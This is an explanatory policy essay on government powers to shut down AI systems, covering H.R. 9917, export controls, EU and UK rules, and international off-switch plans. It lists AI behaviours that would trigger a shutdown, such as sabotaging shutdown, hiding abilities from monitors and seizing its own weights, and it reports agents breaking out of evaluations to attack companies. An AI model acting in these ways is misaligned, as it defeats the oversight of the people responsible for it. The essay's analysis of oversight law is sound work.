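The government's best-tested tool for making an unwilling company switch off its AI is export control. The Commerce Department used it in June to force Anthropic's two newest models offline. Rozenshtein explains that export rules cover technical information as well as goods, and that sharing controlled information with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. The department can impose a licence requirement on one company immediately by sending it an "is informed" letter, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs.

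It is unclear how far these rules apply to AI. They apply most clearly to a model's weights, but customers never receive the weights. They may also cover some outputs, such as instructions for a cyberattack. Regulators have not traditionally treated a foreigner's use of American software over the internet as an export, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to change that. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether access to a model becomes an export just because someone could use its answers to train an imitation. Anthropic complied with the order and the department lifted the controls within three weeks, which left open whether the rules covered that access.

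Even if the government's reading is right, export control is a poor way to shut down a model, because it restricts who may use the model, not whether it runs. A company that checked its users' passports could have obeyed the June order and kept serving Americans. An agent attacking American hospitals from an American data centre might not involve an export at all.

Other powers are weaker or untested. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 asks companies to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, but it bars mandatory licensing, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. The Communications Act of 1934 lets a president close communication facilities after proclaiming a war or the threat of one, but lawyers disagree about how much of the internet that covers. If a data centre's operator refuses to act, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic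 way to get a shutdown is through the courts.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would change

The AI Kill Switch Act, or H.R. 9917, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends. Otherwise it lapses, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

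The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers a company if the company operates such a system, offers it to others through an online service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

The revenue test could exempt the newest models. If a company released a model in March 2027 and earned $5 billion from it by December, the model would still have earned nothing in 2026. On a literal reading, the company would not be covered for that model until January 2028, when the model may already have a successor. A regulator might avoid this by counting revenue from all of a company's large models together. The secretary would also have to update the definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and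 every year after, which would give officials a chance to close the gap.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a system completely or cut off particular users. The secretary would also have to consider requiring gentler steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The last step matters most for people's willingness to use the switch, but the secretary would not have to require it.

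The power to order a shutdown depends on a "covered incident", which can be any of the following outside testing:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
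- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting or getting hold of its own weights.

Three of these four require no damage, so the secretary could step in early against a system that misbehaved. But the secretary must first determine that an incident "has occurred", which is narrower than Lieu's description of the bill. In an interview republished as Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he spoke of shutting down a model that "might have" a catastrophic flaw. The bill might not have authorised the June order against Anthropic, which Lieu cites as proof that it is needed. Officials were worried about a way for people to get past a model's safeguards, and the model had not, as far as anyone has reported, done any of the four things on the list.

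After an incident, the secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and could then order any action proportionate to the incident. The company would have to obey as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and records, warn its users where it could, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check this, inspecting the site if necessary.

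A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force while it waited. The secretary would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. A company that used the full 48 hours could therefore have its system switched off for a week before getting an answer. It would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. The bill sets no expiry date for an order.

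Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. The larger fine is about 15 times the average daily income of a model that only just meets the revenue test. But a model that earns more than $7.3 billion a year brings in more than $20 million a day, so its owner could pay the maximum fine and still have income left over. The government would then need the bill's other remedy, a lawsuit by the attorney general, because a company that ignored a judge's order would be in contempt of court.

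### Unreleased models and tests

The bill's two largest gaps concern models that a company has not released and incidents that happen during tests.

A company might use its most capable model only for its own research, for months or permanently. Because it would not offer the model to others or earn money from selling it, the bill would not require the company to be able to switch the model off, and the secretary could not order a shutdown. This would be true even if the bill covered the company for its commercial products.

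The exclusion for tests has a sensible purpose. Without it, companies would have to report an incident whenever they provoked a model into sabotage or deception to find its faults, and they might do less of this safety research. The bill is less clear about systems that escape from a test. It defines "red-teaming" as testing in a controlled environment, so a system has arguably left the test once it reaches somebody else's computers. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing" without defining it, and a company's lawyers could argue that the phrase covers anything a system does during an evaluation.

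Because of both gaps, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would very probably not have qualified under the bill, a mismatch that Broadband Breakfast points out. The attack began during an evaluation, and nearly all the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model. Even if a court decided that the agents had left the test when they broke out, the bill would still not have covered the main model.

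Yet supporters present the attack as a reason to pass the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, endorsed the bill in a statement that described the models breaking out "during internal evaluations" (MacKenzie, in *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*). The mismatch probably arose because the bill was drafted before OpenAI's role was known. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI revealed that its agents were responsible. By early August, models from Anthropic and Meta had also attacked other companies during cybersecurity tests, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The bill therefore leaves out the setting in which the best-known incidents have happened.

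Congress could fix both problems with small changes. It could extend coverage to any model above the cost threshold, whether or not the company sells it, and make the exclusion for tests end as soon as a system reaches a computer whose owner has not agreed to take part. These changes still might not have stopped the July attack, which was over before OpenAI knew about it, but they would have given officials the authority to keep the research model off afterwards.

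Lieu accepts that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, and calls them "a difficult problem" because people can change them however they like once they are released.

An order could also go to the wrong company. In the hypothetical case of the agent on leased servers, the mid-sized firm running the agent might earn far less than $500 million, and the owner of the building would not be covered. The secretary could order the model's developer to act, but the developer would have no control over the machines. Officials might identify who owns the relevant switch, as Feldgoise and colleagues advise, and still have no legal power over that owner.

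### Other bills in Congress

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed a simpler measure, the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require developers to build in a shutdown mechanism. In September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block (The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)). Rand Paul, another Republican, objected, citing the bill's risks and the need to understand AI regulation better (Bolt's *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* (2026)). The Senate has therefore never voted on the bill's merits.

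Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three broader proposals: the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What it would add | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Orders to slow or stop a system after an incident | In a House committee |
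| AI Emergency Button Act | A built-in shutdown mechanism | Blocked in the Senate in September |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Power to block models, without binding federal safety standards | Not passed |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Not passed |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast abilities grow | Discussion draft |

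A power to block a model before release is easier to use than a kill switch because no customers depend on the model yet, and it can be used without waiting for an incident. But approval at release would not by itself protect against a model that caused harm while its developer was still testing it. Evaluators inside the companies might notice such a problem, so the SAFE AI Act comes closest of these proposals to covering the July attack, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

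The FRONTIER Act has changed a good deal since July. The July version offered audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*) and would have barred states from adding certain obligations. An outline published on 19 November would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does. Lieu says he would reject a bill that treated federal standards as a ceiling.

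Senators from both parties doubted in September that Congress would pass anything soon, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Mark Warner, a Democrat, explained, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Waiting for a disaster before making law is risky because the first one might be too large to learn from.

### California, Europe and Britain

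In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have barred developers from training a very large model until they had the ability to shut it down fully. Unlike H.R. 9917, it would have covered training runs and unreleased models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

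On 18 September 2026, Newsom signed an executive order on AI oversight. It asks experts to consider a shutoff and independent audits, but does not require a shutoff, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. Five days later Newsom named four advisers: Jason Goldman, a former White House technology official, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. They are also considering whether to place independent inspectors inside AI companies (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026)). The proposed kill switch is for frontier models, so Newsom's 2024 objection also applies to it. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor will have to decide what to do with the advice.

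The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or help to run a water supply, to let a human overseer halt the systems safely with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". This requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it, until as late as December 2027 for many of these systems.

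Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and to fine a developer that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is the broadest standing power described here, but it is better suited to a dispute lasting several months than to an emergency. It applies to what companies offer in Europe, so a withdrawn model could keep running elsewhere. The act also exempts AI used only for military purposes.

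The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. The argument in the headline of Hale's report is that a country would still be "steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US". This is a fair objection to Britain halting AI development alone, since it would give up the benefits and remain exposed to the danger. It is a weaker objection to emergency powers over machines on British soil, because a minister could use them during an attack to stop an agent in a London data centre, whoever had built the AI.

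### Who should hold the switch

Lisa Klaassen and Frazier think lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who can order a shutdown, what the order would shut off, and when it would be justified. H.R. 9917 is clearest about who can give the order. The secretary must consult two other officials but does not need their agreement, and the president can dismiss all three officials.

Critics of the June order feared this concentration of power. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the government use them for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The R Street Institute reports that the Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation it had never before applied to an American company. Anthropic was still fighting the label in court when the June order arrived. According to CEPA, a foreign-policy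 research centre, the government had reviewed and cleared the model before its launch, then disabled it within 24 hours of a complaint from another company. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order.

None of this proves that officials acted out of spite. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown the danger and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. But the order was not published, so outsiders could not tell whether it was a safety measure or a punishment. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process. Dario Amodei had asked for much the same days before the order. He supported giving the government power to block dangerous models, but with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

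H.R. 9917 would provide some of this protection, since it lists the grounds for an order and requires a report to Congress. An expiry date on shutdown orders would add more. When an American federal judge issues a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, it normally lapses after 14 days unless the judge extends it. Under a similar rule, officials could stop an AI at once but would soon have to show a judge their evidence.

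A government might also fail to use the switch, perhaps to protect a favoured company or an AI that its own army relied on. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, describes a case in which a developer notices a serious problem in a rival's system and may need days to persuade the right people to stop it. Giving the switch to more people makes a failure to act less likely but a wrongful shutdown more likely, unless several of them have to agree.

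Suppose that each of three independent bodies has a 10 per cent chance of failing to act when it should, and a 1 per cent chance each year of ordering a shutdown when it should not. These figures are invented.

| Who must order the shutdown | Chance that a needed shutdown does not happen | Chance of a wrongful shutdown each year |
|---|---|---|
| One body | 10 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Any one of the three | 0.1 per cent | 3 per cent |
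| Any two of the three | 2.8 per cent | 0.03 per cent |
| All three | 27 per cent | 0.0001 per cent |

Requiring two of the three bodies to agree is better in both respects than relying on one. But the advantage depends on the bodies being independent, and three officials who answer to the same president may all make the same mistake. A court, an independent regulator and a minister would be a better combination, though slower.

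Hackers are another worry, though the danger depends on the design. Under H.R. 9917, the secretary would send an order and the company's staff would carry it out, so a hacker would have to forge an order or break into the company's own controls, which most developers need anyway. Hacking is a more serious worry for chips that stop working without a licence.

### An off-switch shared between countries

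National laws cannot stop an AI that runs abroad. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) details MIRI's proposal for an international off-switch. If governments used it, they would impose a global moratorium on frontier AI until researchers could justify confidence in continuing, perhaps decades later. Barnett and Scher want both the switch and the halt, but they argue that even people who see no need for a halt should want humanity to be able to carry one out.

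Barnett and Scher compare this international plan with three others, which differ in who has the power to stop AI. If governments regulate lightly, companies keep most of that power. If the United States races ahead and takes control of AI development everywhere, the US government holds it. If countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects, as *Superintelligence Strategy* describes, each country's rivals have some power to stop its projects. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control as low only under the international plan. They rate the risks of losing control, war, and a lasting bad regime as high under the American project.

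These ratings are their own judgements. They call their favoured plan difficult to implement and "not a complete strategy", and give it a middling risk of locking in a bad regime, since a body able to stop AI everywhere would be very powerful. Their agenda contains about 400 research questions. Those about the off-switch include how to persuade countries to build it, how many countries a halt would need and how soon, which computing power to monitor once a halt has begun, and how to prevent the secret use of known chips. They also ask what could control AI besides chips and security, which will matter more if powerful models need fewer chips in future.

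The plan would need the United States and China, and their leaders have so far agreed on very little that anyone could enforce. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said afterwards they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026).

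The promise about military decisions does not ensure that an AI can be switched off, because a person can approve every strike it recommends and still be unable to do the job without it. Neither leader offered a way to check the other's compliance or gave anyone the authority to order a shutdown. The most practical step came two months earlier, when the US announced a channel through which the two governments could tell each other about AI incidents. A warning could help the other country notice a problem in time, but neither government has promised to switch anything off when it receives one.
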